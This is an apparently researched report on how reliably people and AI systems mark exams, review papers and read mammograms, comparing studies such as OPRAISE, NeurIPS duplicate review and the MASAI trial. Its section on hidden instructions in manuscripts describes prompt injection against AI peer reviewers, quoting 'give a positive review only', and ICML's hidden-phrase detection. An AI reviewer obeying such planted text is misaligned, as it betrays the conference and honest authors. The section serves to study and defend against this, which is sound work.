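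These figures depend on the width of the grades as well as the marking. Suppose the total error has a standard deviation of 4 marks and each grade is 20 marks wide. A student in the middle of a grade has a 99% chance of receiving that grade, while a student two marks above the lower boundary has a 69% chance. If students are spread evenly across the grade, the average chance is 84%. With grades only 10 marks wide, the average falls to 68%, although the marking is no worse. Some of the gap between mathematics and English may therefore come from how widely the papers spread students' marks.

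An English essay may deserve any of several marks, but the boards record only one as definitive, so Rhead and colleagues call the comparison relatively stringent. A figure of 0.52 therefore doesn't mean that 48% of students got a wrong grade.

Adding the variances could make the marking look better than it is, because it assumes that errors on different questions are unrelated. This is reasonable when different people mark a student's answers, since one marker's harshness partly cancels another's leniency. If the error on each of ten questions has a standard deviation of one mark, unrelated errors give the total a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.2 marks. If a single marker made the same error on all ten answers, it would be 10 marks. Errors could add up in the same way if one model marked a whole qualification.

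### Three models and 761 psychology essays

The Texas engine learns to mark each question from answers that humans have already marked, and universities rarely have enough of these. In the OPRAISE project, led from Cambridge, 125 students at three universities volunteered 761 pieces of marked psychology work from 87 assignments, an average of fewer than nine per assignment. A general-purpose language model can mark an essay without such examples, and the project tested how well this works.

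ai@cam (2026), a Cambridge programme that supported the project, announced the first report, OPRAISE's *AI in University Assessment*, on 29 May 2026. A fuller account followed in October from Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model tried 27 versions of the marking instructions on a fifth of the essays, and the researchers kept the version that gave it the smallest errors. The models then marked the other 608 essays. The table compares the human marks with a weighted average of the three models' marks. British universities group marks into degree bands: 70 or more earns a First, a mark in the 60s an upper second, one in the 50s a lower second and one in the 40s a Third, while anything below 40 fails.

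| University | Same degree band | Average gap in marks | QWK | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Nottingham | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 35% | 8.3 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

A rule that gave every essay an upper second (a mark in the 60s) would have matched the human markers' band for 36% of the test essays at Manchester Metropolitan, slightly more often than three language models did. At Cambridge the same rule would have matched 53%, ten points below the models. Unlike the rule, the models could put essays in order, though only weakly at Manchester Metropolitan.

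The models' average error was 3.1 marks higher at Manchester Metropolitan than at Cambridge. Manchester Metropolitan has more essays at the top and bottom of the scale, where the models did badly, but Corsi and colleagues estimate that the mix of grades accounts for only about 0.4 marks of the difference. Among essays that people had marked in the 60s, the models' average error was still 5.4 marks at Manchester Metropolitan and 2.4 at Cambridge.

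The best instructions also differed between models. Including the university's full marking criteria helped none of the models and increased Gemini's average error by 1.3 marks. None of the three chosen versions included the full criteria, which is awkward for a university that tells students it will mark them against those criteria.

### Consistent and wrong

All three models were very consistent. When OPRAISE had them mark 100 essays again over five days, Gemini gave identical marks 99% of the time, Claude 98% and GPT-5.4 84%. A human marker would struggle to be this consistent, but consistency doesn't show that the models' judgements are sound, because they repeat bad judgements too.

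The models' main fault was compressing marks towards the middle. On average, the combined models gave almost 12 marks too many to essays that people had marked below 50, and almost 12 too few to First-class essays. Their marks for essays in the low 60s were about right. Two essays ten marks apart on the human scale had expected machine marks only 2.5 to 3 apart. A check of average marks would have missed most of this, because the errors at the two ends largely cancel.

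Averaging the models' marks didn't help, because the models often made the same mistakes. All three erred in the same direction on 63% of essays, whereas Corsi and colleagues would expect 19% if the errors were unrelated. The models agreed with each other most closely at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with the human markers. A university that used a second model to check the first could easily mistake a shared error for confirmation that the mark was right.

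Explicitly telling the models to avoid bunching marks in the middle also failed to improve any of them, and it made Claude less accurate. The researchers then tried stretching the marks afterwards to match the human spread. Compared with simply shifting all the marks up, this raised QWK by 0.04 for the combined models but added 1.15 marks to the average error, because stretching enlarges mistakes as well as real differences.

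The way the researchers chose the instructions may have contributed to the compression. They picked the version with the smallest root mean squared error, and a marker who can't tell good essays from bad ones can keep that error low by giving marks near the average. This selection method can't be the whole explanation, because compression also appeared in a study that didn't use it.

In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, an August study from Cardiff and Sheffield Hallam, Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) had two versions of ChatGPT mark 50 first-year bioscience essays on seven criteria. They tried four set-ups, two of which showed ChatGPT human marks for other essays. ChatGPT's average marks were higher than the human markers' in most set-ups, by up to 7.3 marks, and its marks covered a narrower range in all of them. From their model of the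 results, Kay and colleagues predict that ChatGPT would give about 66 to an essay that human markers gave 50, and about 67 to one they gave 80.

In that study, average errors were larger for individual criteria than for the overall marks. One set-up gave 16 marks too many for content on average, and another gave 8 too few for presentation. Weighting and adding the criteria brought the averages closer to the human ones, but the overall mark for a single essay still differed from the human mark by up to 24.

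Re-marking was also less consistent than in the OPRAISE study. For GPT-5.1 Instant, the newer of the two versions, the intraclass correlation between repeated runs was only 0.50 on one criterion. Kay and colleagues used the ordinary web interface, as a student would, while Corsi and colleagues used direct access with the randomness setting at zero. A finding that a model marks consistently therefore applies only to the set-up tested.

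### The limit set by noisy human marks

Both studies compared the machine with a single human mark for each essay, and that mark contains error of its own. Suppose two people mark the same essays independently and their marks correlate at 0.6. Each person's mark is the essay's true mark plus some error:

H₁ = T + e₁ and H₂ = T + e₂

If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true mark, and both markers are equally noisy, all the correlation between them comes from T. The true marks then account for 60% of the variance in either person's marks. A perfect marker, who gave every essay its true mark, would correlate with one human marker at:

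√0.6 ≈ 0.77

The formula, like Uto's ceiling for QWK, can't detect an error that all markers share. Such an error would make the human markers look more reliable than they are, and so would letting the second marker see the first one's mark.

Nobody marked the OPRAISE essays a second time for the study, so how closely two human markers would agree on them is unknown. Corsi and colleagues cite earlier work on British psychology degrees in which first and second markers' marks correlated at between 0.47 and 0.93 on compulsory courses. In another study, pairs of examiners marked university exam answers blind, and their marks correlated at between 0.47 and 0.72. Unreliable human marking limits how high the machine's correlation with the human marks can be. Dividing that correlation by this ceiling gives an estimate of the machine's correlation with the true marks.

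| If two human markers correlate at | A perfect marker would reach | Cambridge, corrected | Nottingham, corrected | Manchester Metropolitan, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

At Cambridge, noise in the human marks could explain almost all of the shortfall or only a little of it, depending on the assumption. At the other two universities, the models fall well short under all of these assumptions. The formula applies only approximately to the rank correlations in the table. The universities had also moderated the human marks, which may have made them more reliable than one person's first mark. If so, noise would explain less of the shortfall.

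The comparison between universities is less secure. The models may have ranked essays equally well at every university but looked worse where the human marks were less reliable. For that to explain the whole gap, human marks at Manchester Metropolitan would have to be about a third as reliable as those at Cambridge. If two markers' marks correlated at 0.93 at Cambridge, for instance, they would have to correlate at about 0.31 at Manchester Metropolitan. That seems unlikely, but only a second, blind marking of a sample at each university could rule it out.

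Noise in human marks also creates an appearance of compression. Some essays with very high human marks were lucky in their marker, so a perfect marker would give the group lower marks on average. With an average mark of 63 and a correlation of 0.6 between human markers, the essays that one person marked at 73 would have true marks averaging 69. A perfect marker would seem to be taking Firsts away from good students. At that correlation, a ten-mark difference in human marks would shrink to six on average with a perfect marker, or to 4.7 if the correlation were only 0.47.

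The models reduced it to three or less, so noise probably accounts for some but not most of the compression that Corsi and colleagues report. Their conclusion that the models mark the best and worst essays badly still holds, although "almost 12 marks" overstates how far the machine's marks were from what those essays deserved.

### What the models reward

The May report from OPRAISE described the models as oversensitive to language, giving higher marks to longer essays with a wider vocabulary and more complex sentences, while links between such features and the human marks were "broadly negligible". For the October analysis, Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each essay and combined them into six groups. They found instead that the group covering length and density of information was the strongest predictor of both human and machine marks, and that richness of vocabulary also predicted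 both. Sentence complexity was the only group linked to the machine marks alone, raising them but having no detectable effect on the human marks.

The models' marks did depend more on language overall. The six groups of features, together with the university, explained 32% to 37% of the variation in each model's marks, compared with 11.1% for the human marks. Random error in the human marks again exaggerates the difference, because no feature of an essay can predict it. If 60% of the variance in human marks is not random error, these factors explain 18.5% of that part (11.1/0.6), which is still well below the figure for any of the models.

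Students who understand more psychology may also write longer and richer essays, so these results don't show that the models marked prose style instead of psychology. The effect of sentence complexity is harder to defend, because the human markers saw no merit in complex sentences. It could disadvantage students writing in a second language, and it gives all students a reason to make their sentences needlessly complex. A university could test for this effect by rewriting some essays in shorter sentences with the same content and having the model mark both versions.

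### Questions with a right answer

Models are much better at marking questions with a definite answer. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) compared up to five models with human markers at Durham University on several kinds of physics work. Except for the plots, the table gives results for the average of the five models' marks.

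| Task | Average error, as a share of the marks available | Rank correlation with human marks |
|---|---|---|
| University exam questions, no solution supplied | 22% | 0.70 |
| School and textbook questions, no solution supplied | 13% | 0.85 |
| The same, with the correct solution | 8% | 0.89 |
| The same, with a false solution | 32% | 0.77 |
| Essays, no guidance supplied | 13% | 0.09 |
| Essays, with guidance and marked examples | 3% | 0.03 |
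| Scientific plots (three models, separately) | 6–10% | 0.84–0.91 |

The results for exam, school and textbook questions probably overstate how well the models mark, because older language models wrote all the answers. Yeadon and colleagues had no student answers they could use, and they treat these results as an upper bound on performance in real marking. Even when they had the correct solution, the models had an average error of 8%, compared with 5% for the human markers.

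The researchers made the false solutions by altering correct ones, for example by changing a sign or multiplying the answer by ten. The models then marked correct answers down for not matching the false solutions. On five questions that needed several steps, all five models gave zero to an answer that the human markers had given full marks. The models could still tell better answers from worse ones fairly well, so the correlation fell much less than the accuracy.

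If a language model marked a live exam, every student could lose the same marks because of a misprint in the mark scheme, whereas one of several hundred human markers would probably query it. Seeding would catch the fault if the senior examiners had set the definitive marks by working through the answers themselves, but not if they had relied on the same faulty scheme.

The essay results show that average error can be misleading. When the researchers added marked examples to the guidance, the error fell from 13% to 3%, which is less than the typical gap of about seven marks between two human markers. Yet the models ranked the essays no better than chance. They had learned roughly what marks people give, and they gave marks in that range regardless of an essay's quality.

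These essays were a poor test of any marker, though. The five human markers barely agreed with each other, with an average correlation of 0.054. Averaging their marks helps, but by the same reasoning as before even a perfect marker would correlate with that average at only about 0.47:

√[5 × 0.054 / (1 + 4 × 0.054)] ≈ 0.47

The models fell below the human figure of 0.054, but with only 55 scripts that figure is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. If it is zero, the human marks contain no ranking for a model to match. Yeadon and colleagues sensibly advise departments to check whether their human markers agree before asking whether a model can mark alongside them.

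The type of question also determines whether disagreement between models is a useful way to choose which answers people should mark. On the school and textbook questions, sending people the 20% of answers on which the models differed most would have given them the answers that accounted for 59% of all the marking error. When only one answer is right and two models disagree, at least one of them must be wrong. On essays, the method did worse than choosing at random.

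### Choosing the better of two scripts

Comparative judgement avoids marks altogether. A judge sees two scripts, chooses the better one, and moves on to another pair. After many such choices by several judges, a statistical model places all the scripts on one scale. In the common Bradley–Terry version, if scripts A and B have quality a and b, the chance that a judge prefers A is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

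A script one unit better than another wins 73% of their comparisons, and a script two units better wins 88%. The software finds the values that best fit all the choices. To turn these values into grades, someone has to include scripts whose grades are already known or decide where the grade boundaries fall.

No More Marking, a British company, sells a comparative-judgement system to schools and now offers AI judges as well as human ones. It therefore has a commercial interest in the results it publishes about the AI judges. The three university studies tested only marks, so they provide no independent evidence for or against those results.

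In principle the method deals with some of the faults in those studies. A judge who only chooses between scripts can't mark harshly or generously, or bunch marks in the middle of a scale. But a model that gives extra marks for complicated sentences would probably also choose the script that has more of them. If it did so consistently, the scale produced from its choices would look very reliable and still be wrong. Pairs in which the plainer script is better would be a good test for this.

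Human judges' mistakes limit the agreement figures here too. Suppose two human judges agree on 80% of pairs, each has the same chance p of choosing the better script, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so p² + (1 − p)² = 0.8, and p is about 0.89. A perfect judge would therefore disagree with a human judge on about one pair in nine. Real judges make most of their mistakes on close pairs, so agreement also depends on how many close pairs a test includes. A seller could raise the agreement figure by pairing strong scripts with weak ones.

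### Ofqual's rule and the arguments over it

Ofqual does not let exam boards use AI as the only marker of a student's work. It told them this in September 2023 and repeated the rule in a policy paper (Ofqual, 2024), explaining that its regulations require human judgement in marking decisions and that bias, inaccuracy or a lack of transparency could make AI marking unfair. In its guidance *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*, the awarding body Gateway Qualifications points to the underlying definition of an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking."

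In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper that Ofqual published in January 2026, Williamson writes that Ofqual is particularly supportive of work on AI for quality assurance, such as checking human marks. She argues that agreement with human marks is not enough to show that a machine's marks are valid. She says exam boards also need evidence about what the marks respond to, whether they are fair to different groups and how they affect teaching, and that they need more of this evidence when the machine has more influence on the result. Williamson sees principled arguments for AI marking under the right conditions, but no general case for it on present evidence.

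Ofqual updated its policy paper on 16 July 2026, with more emphasis on innovation and growth. The rule seems unchanged. According to BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, a notice from an association of teachers of deaf children, Ofqual says its "regulatory approach remains the same".

Human inconsistency is the main argument against the rule. Where students have a 52% chance of getting the senior examiner's grade, it is hard to insist that human marking is the safe choice. The e-Assessment Association, whose members include technology companies, makes a similar argument in *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*. It cites a project in which AI agreed with moderated benchmark marks on more than 91% of responses and referred uncertain ones to people. But the association doesn't say what kind of questions these were, and 91% could be excellent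 for essays but poor for one-word answers. It also doesn't say how many responses went to people or how much agreement chance alone would produce.

The rule also applies equally to all types of question. The Durham results suggest that models are close to being useful markers of short physics questions, but the OPRAISE results suggest that they are far from it for essays. If accuracy were the only concern, Ofqual could reasonably set different rules for the two. However, its first reason for the rule is that markers must be people, and this would still apply if the models became more accurate.

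The best argument for the rule is that the same fault in a single model could affect every answer from every student, so that the errors add up, as in the ten-question example, instead of partly cancelling. A harsh human marker affects only the answers in that marker's queue, and other people usually mark the rest of the student's work. None of these studies measured whether a model misjudges the same student in the same direction from one question to the next. But a preference for a certain prose style would have that effect, because a student's style carries over between answers. Any board that wants to use one model for a whole qualification should measure this first.

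It is still unclear how much human involvement the rule requires, and Williamson lists the type and degree needed as an open question. Ofqual's policy refers to AI as a "sole" marker, while Williamson at one point writes that using it as a "sole or primary" marker would break the rules. The Texas system, in which no person reads about 72% of the answers, would probably fail under either wording. A system in which a person glances at every machine mark and approves it might pass under Ofqual's wording.

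OPRAISE's advisory board took the firmer view that people should always have final authority over marks. Students and staff in the project's focus groups agreed, and some students said they would feel "cheated" if AI marked their work. The board, like Ofqual, saw more promise in having a machine mark independently of the human marker and sending large disagreements between them to another person.

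With models like these, such a check would work badly on essays. Suppose a university reviewed every essay on which the human and machine marks were ten or more apart. For Firsts and for essays below 50, the machine's marks differ from the human's by about 12 on average, so reviewers would spend much of their time on the best and worst essays, most of which had been marked correctly. A tired marker who gave every essay 62 would rarely trigger a review, because the machine tends to give about 62 too.

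## Duplicate review of scientific papers

Experts in the same field often disagree about how good a research paper is, so no one can set a definitive mark for it, as senior examiners can for an exam answer. An auditor can still measure how consistent the decisions are by giving the same papers to two independent panels and counting how often the panels disagree.

The organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, have twice carried out duplicate reviews of papers. Machine-learning conferences review full papers, as journals do, and the best-known ones reject about three-quarters of them. At NeurIPS, three or more reviewers usually score each paper, an area chair weighs their reviews and recommends a decision, and more senior researchers help settle borderline cases.

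### The NeurIPS experiments

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe the first experiment, which they ran as chairs of the 2014 conference. They picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each of these papers to two committees. They had assigned reviewers to the committees at random and area chairs by hand.

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment in 2021 with a larger sample. They didn't tell the committees which papers had a duplicate, but the people who submitted those papers knew because they had to answer two sets of reviews. In both years, a paper was generally accepted if either committee wanted to accept it.

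| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
| Both accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreements, as a share of all papers | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Share of accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |

The last two rows describe the same decisions, although one figure is about a quarter and the other about a half. If two committees each accept 24 of the same 100 papers, and 12 papers are accepted by both, then each committee has accepted 12 papers that the other rejected. They disagree on 24% of all the papers, but half of the papers each committee accepted were rejected by the other. The first figure is lower because it includes the committees' agreement on the 64 papers they both rejected.

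More generally, if each committee accepts a share *a* of the papers, and the other committee rejects a share *r* of those, the share of all papers on which they disagree is:

d = 2 × a × r

When *r* is a half, *d* equals the acceptance rate, which at NeurIPS is about a quarter.

The share of all papers on which two committees disagree can make a very arbitrary choice look consistent. In 2021 the committees also selected the best papers for talks. One committee of each pair chose 29 in total and the other chose 25, with only three in common. They disagreed on just 48 of the 882 papers, or 5.4%, but 89% of the selections were not matched by the other committee. Someone who wants to know how much can be inferred from a paper's acceptance needs the share of accepted papers that the other committee did not accept. An author whose paper was rejected may want to know how often the other committee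 accepted papers that one committee had rejected, which was 14.9% of the time.

Committees that accepted papers at random, at the 2021 acceptance rate, would have disagreed on 35.1% of them. The real committees disagreed on 23.0%, about a third less, which corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of 0.34. The 23.0% figure counts 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews as agreements. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6%.

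Some of these disagreements were narrow. Area chairs had marked certain decisions as ones that could go either way, and counting those as agreements lowers the disagreement rate from 23.0% to 16.0%. On 24 papers, however, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions.

### What two panels can't reveal

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, popularised this kind of exercise as a noise audit, and Beygelzimer and colleagues describe the 2014 experiment as one. Like the insurance company's audit in Nesterak's interview with Kahneman, it uses no correct answer, so it can't reveal an error that both committees make. Suppose each committee's score for a paper is the paper's true quality *q*, plus an error *s* that both committees make, plus an error of its own:

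S₁ = q + s + e₁ and S₂ = q + s + e₂

The audit uses only the difference between the two scores, e₁ − e₂. The shared error *s* cancels out, so it doesn't affect the result, whatever its size. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both choose papers by the number of references, which would make their decisions perfectly consistent but wrong.

The same problem affects Cortes and Lawrence's analysis of reviewers' scores, which splits each score into a part common to all of a paper's reviewers (variance 1.28), a part for how harsh or generous the reviewer is (0.24), and a part for that reviewer's opinion of that paper (1.27). After a correction for harshness, about half of the variation in scores therefore came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share. Cortes and Lawrence call the common part "objective quality", but it would also include any fashion that every reviewer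 followed.

Adding reviewers also seems to help less than it would if their opinions were independent. Under this model, the average scores of two three-person committees would then correlate at about 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27/3), or 0.75, but the actual correlation was 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence compare 0.55 with 0.50, but 0.50 is the model's correlation between two single reviewers. Reviewers on the same committee may share errors that the other committee doesn't, and averaging scores within a committee can't remove them.

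Cortes and Lawrence compared review scores with an outside measure, citations over the following seven years. Among 414 accepted papers, the correlation between scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the rejected papers they traced to other outlets, higher scores were associated with more citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. That may be slightly too harsh, because accepted papers have a narrow range of scores, which weakens any correlation, and a paper can be excellent without being popular.

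Duplicate committees also double the work on every paper in the sample. *The Review Lottery* (2026) instead estimates noise at another conference from its ordinary reviews, so monitoring noise takes less work. Its simulation of two three-reviewer committees produced a disagreement rate close to the 23.0% that NeurIPS measured in 2021.

Duplicate review can miss errors that the committees share, and this matters more if they rely on AI. Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, reports a University of Auckland study in which the steadiest model gave the same score in all ten runs for only 56.5% of papers. Requiring ten identical scores is a strict test. A model with an independent 94% chance of giving its usual score on each run would do about as well.

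*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that when AI systems reviewed 60 papers, their scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. Two committees that both followed the same AI model would agree far more often than the NeurIPS committees did, and a noise audit would record a great improvement, even if the model's scores had little relation to those of human reviewers.

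### AI comments on draft reviews

At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2025, organisers gave AI a much smaller role. Reviewers wrote and scored their own reviews, and a system built on the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 commented on the text. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of the system.

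Before reviewing began, the papers were randomly split into three equal groups, with none, half or all of each paper's reviews eligible for comments. About an hour after a reviewer submitted an eligible review, the system could post comments asking the reviewer to make a vague criticism more specific, pointing to a passage that already answered a question, or objecting to an unprofessional remark. Only the reviewer and the conference's programme chairs saw the comments, and the reviewer could ignore them.

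Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received comments and 9.4% of the 22,364 in the control group. This comparison slightly overstates the system's effect because it leaves out 3,521 eligible reviews that received no comments, most of which needed none. Even if reviewers revised none of those, the rate for all eligible reviews would be 22.4%, more than double the control group's.

Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But Thakkar and colleagues drew these 100 from reviews that had received three or four comments and whose reviewers had adopted more than 60% of them. The 89% figure therefore applies to revisions that followed most of the advice, and doesn't show how good the average revision was.

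Length may also have influenced the readers, since reviewers who revised after receiving comments added an average of 80 words. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) describes an experiment at NeurIPS 2022 in which researchers padded ten reviews without adding content, and evaluators rated the padded versions higher.

ICLR accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one eligible review and 30.8% of the others, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. With about 7,700 papers in the first group and 3,850 in the second, the data are compatible with an effect on the acceptance rate anywhere from a tiny fall to a rise of about three percentage points.

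The acceptance rate can stay the same even if different papers get in. To learn whether the comments made decisions more consistent, the organisers could have sent some papers to two committees with comments and others to two committees without.

A larger trial at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026 has the same limitation. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared two rules for reviewers. One banned language models, and the other allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews but not for judging them. The conference accepted 27.0% of the 1,686 papers randomly switched to the ban and 26.5% of the 15,191 under the looser rule. Average scores were nearly identical.

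In an anonymous survey, however, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a model, and 36.5% of those under the looser rule reported a use that it prohibited. The trial therefore measures the effect of changing a conference's policy, which may differ from the effect of reviewers actually stopping their use of AI.

### AI reviews beside human ones

At its 2026 conference, AAAI-26, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence gave all 22,977 papers in the main track's full review one clearly labelled AI review, in addition to at least two human reviews in the first phase. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which examined each paper in five stages, covering areas such as correctness and significance, and then criticised and revised its own draft. It finished the reviews in less than a day and cost under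 $1 a paper. The AI reviews contained no score or recommendation. People read them with the human reviews and made all the decisions.

The organisers then asked authors and committee members to rate reviews on a five-point scale, and received 5,834 responses. AI reviews scored better than human reviews on six of nine criteria, and their largest lead was 0.67 points, for identifying technical errors. They scored worse on the other three: exaggerating minor issues, making technical errors of their own and giving unhelpful suggestions. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found something a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed something a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper.

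*Assessing the Quality of Human- and AI-Generated Peer Reviews at AAAI 2026* (University of Texas at Austin, 2025) gives the aim of its survey as comparing "usefulness and factual accuracy". However, asking people whether a review is accurate measures their opinion of it. They may approve of a confident, detailed review even if some of its criticisms are false, and they won't report errors they don't notice.

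Respondents knew which reviews came from AI, and more than half said the AI had exceeded their expectations, so some may have rated it generously for that reason. Authors also have a reason to resent a human reviewer who recommends rejection, whereas the AI made no recommendations. Authors sent only 575 responses about AI reviews, covering at most 2.5% of the papers.

Authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews, while committee members supplied 71% of the ratings of AI reviews. Biswas and colleagues found that the differences between ratings of AI and human reviews were consistently smaller among committee members than among authors.

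The organisers' case rests on more than popularity. Authors know their own papers well and can check whether a reported mistake in an equation is real, so the rating for technical errors deserves more trust than a rating of general usefulness.

Biswas and colleagues also tested the system by having a language model plant 783 flaws in copies of published papers. It found 64% of them, compared with 43% for a model given a single prompt. The system found 76% of the flaws in correctness but only 45% of those in significance, which fits respondents' complaints that it judged a paper's importance badly.

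This test is better evidence of accuracy than the survey, but it measures only missed errors, so a reviewer that objected to everything would score very well. Another model judged whether each review had identified the flaw, and no human reviewers took the same test. They might have done poorly, since Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews mentioned a planted flaw.

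Later comparisons have mostly refined how opinion is measured. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid experts that journal editors and authors had considered unusually good. The AI reviews scored higher on every measure they could construct. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that both an AI judge and former journal editors preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of cases.

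Hiding whether a person or an AI wrote a review prevents the label from influencing the judge, but an AI judge may share the AI reviewer's preferences. King and Worthington also mention two smaller studies with opposite results. At one medical journal, human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT, but editors at another preferred AI reviews on five of seven criteria.

NeurIPS designed a trial for its 2026 conference in which reviewers work without AI, with a language model and little guidance, or with a language model and structured guidance. Each participating reviewer is assigned one of these methods separately for each paper. Area chairs rate the reviews without knowing which method produced them, which should allow a fair comparison of how good the reviews seem. The organisers could also measure accuracy by having experts check a sample of factual claims from each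 kind of review against the papers, counting both false criticisms and missed errors.

Baumann and colleagues compared human and AI-generated reviews of 8,015 ICLR papers that had both. The average human score ranked a randomly chosen accepted paper above a randomly chosen rejected one about 82% of the time, and the average AI score did so 71% of the time. They treat this as a drawback of using AI. But people made the acceptance decisions, probably with the human reviews in mind, so the result shows that the human scores better match human judgement, but not whether the human or AI judgement was right.

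### Instructions hidden in manuscripts

A language model may follow an instruction such as "give a positive review only" in a paper it is reviewing, whereas a human reviewer who found it would probably report it. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) examines 18 manuscripts on the preprint server arXiv that contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers. The paper rejects the defence that these were traps for reviewers who use AI against the rules, because the instructions consistently favoured the authors, which a trap would not need to do.

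*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers of ICML 2026 detected reviewers who used AI after agreeing not to. They hid instructions in each paper telling a language model to include two phrases, drawn at random from a list of 170,000, in its review. They caught 506 of these reviewers and rejected 497 papers connected with them. They put the chance of even one false accusation at 1 in 10,000. The method mainly catches people who paste a model's output without changing it. It flagged about 1.5% of reviews under the ban, while 22.5% of surveyed reviewers admitted using AI.

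Hidden prompts meant to catch AI-written reviews can also harm innocent authors. NeurIPS used such prompts in 2026. *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports that one reviewer, Sören Auer, at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the hidden text. He changed his mind when he found hidden instructions in a second paper.

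In tests before the ICML deadline, most models followed the organisers' instructions to add two harmless phrases more than 80% of the time. An author could exploit the same weakness to influence a machine reviewer. The success rate might be lower, since changing a verdict is a bigger request, and *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) finds that some models resist manipulation much better than others. A conference would have to test the exact system it planned to use, and retest it whenever the model or its instructions changed.

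Authors can influence a machine reviewer with visible text, so searching papers for hidden text would not solve the problem. Baumann and colleagues had language models rewrite 60 papers, using an AI review of each but no new experiments. AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, at a cost of about 25 cents a paper. Part of that increase might be deserved for clearer writing, but they found that most of the changes were stylistic and that many of the more substantial ones added interpretations the results didn't support.

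Conference rules generally allow authors to use AI for writing, so this kind of rewriting is hard to prohibit. Authors at AAAI-26 had little to gain from it, because the AI review had no score and people made the decisions. They would have much more to gain at a conference that counted an AI score in its decisions.

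## AI-supported breast screening and the cancers found later

Unlike a conference's decision to accept a paper, a breast screening decision can often be proved right or wrong by later events, because a cancer that radiologists miss may cause symptoms within a year or two. Researchers can therefore judge a division of work between radiologists and AI by what later happened to the women.

European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts. If the readers suspect cancer, the programme recalls the woman for further tests. Two radiologists settle difficult cases at a consensus meeting. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. Double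 reading takes twice the work for this modest gain, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

### How the Swedish trial changed double reading

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether AI could pick out the scans that need a second reader. It enrolled 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. After the radiographer had taken the images, software randomly allocated each woman to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. Neither the woman nor the radiographer knew which group she was in, but the radiologists did. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's scans to read, so those who liked the AI couldn't choose it.

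In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more. Radiologists saw the score from the start but were told to turn on the marks only after reading the scan themselves. They were also told to recall the women with the riskiest 1% of scans unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They made the final decision, and they recalled only 38.9% of the women in this group.

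Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report the full results on detection and workload in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*.

| | AI-supported screening | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
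| False positives (recalled, no cancer found) | 772 | 765 |
| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Readings, including consensus meetings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

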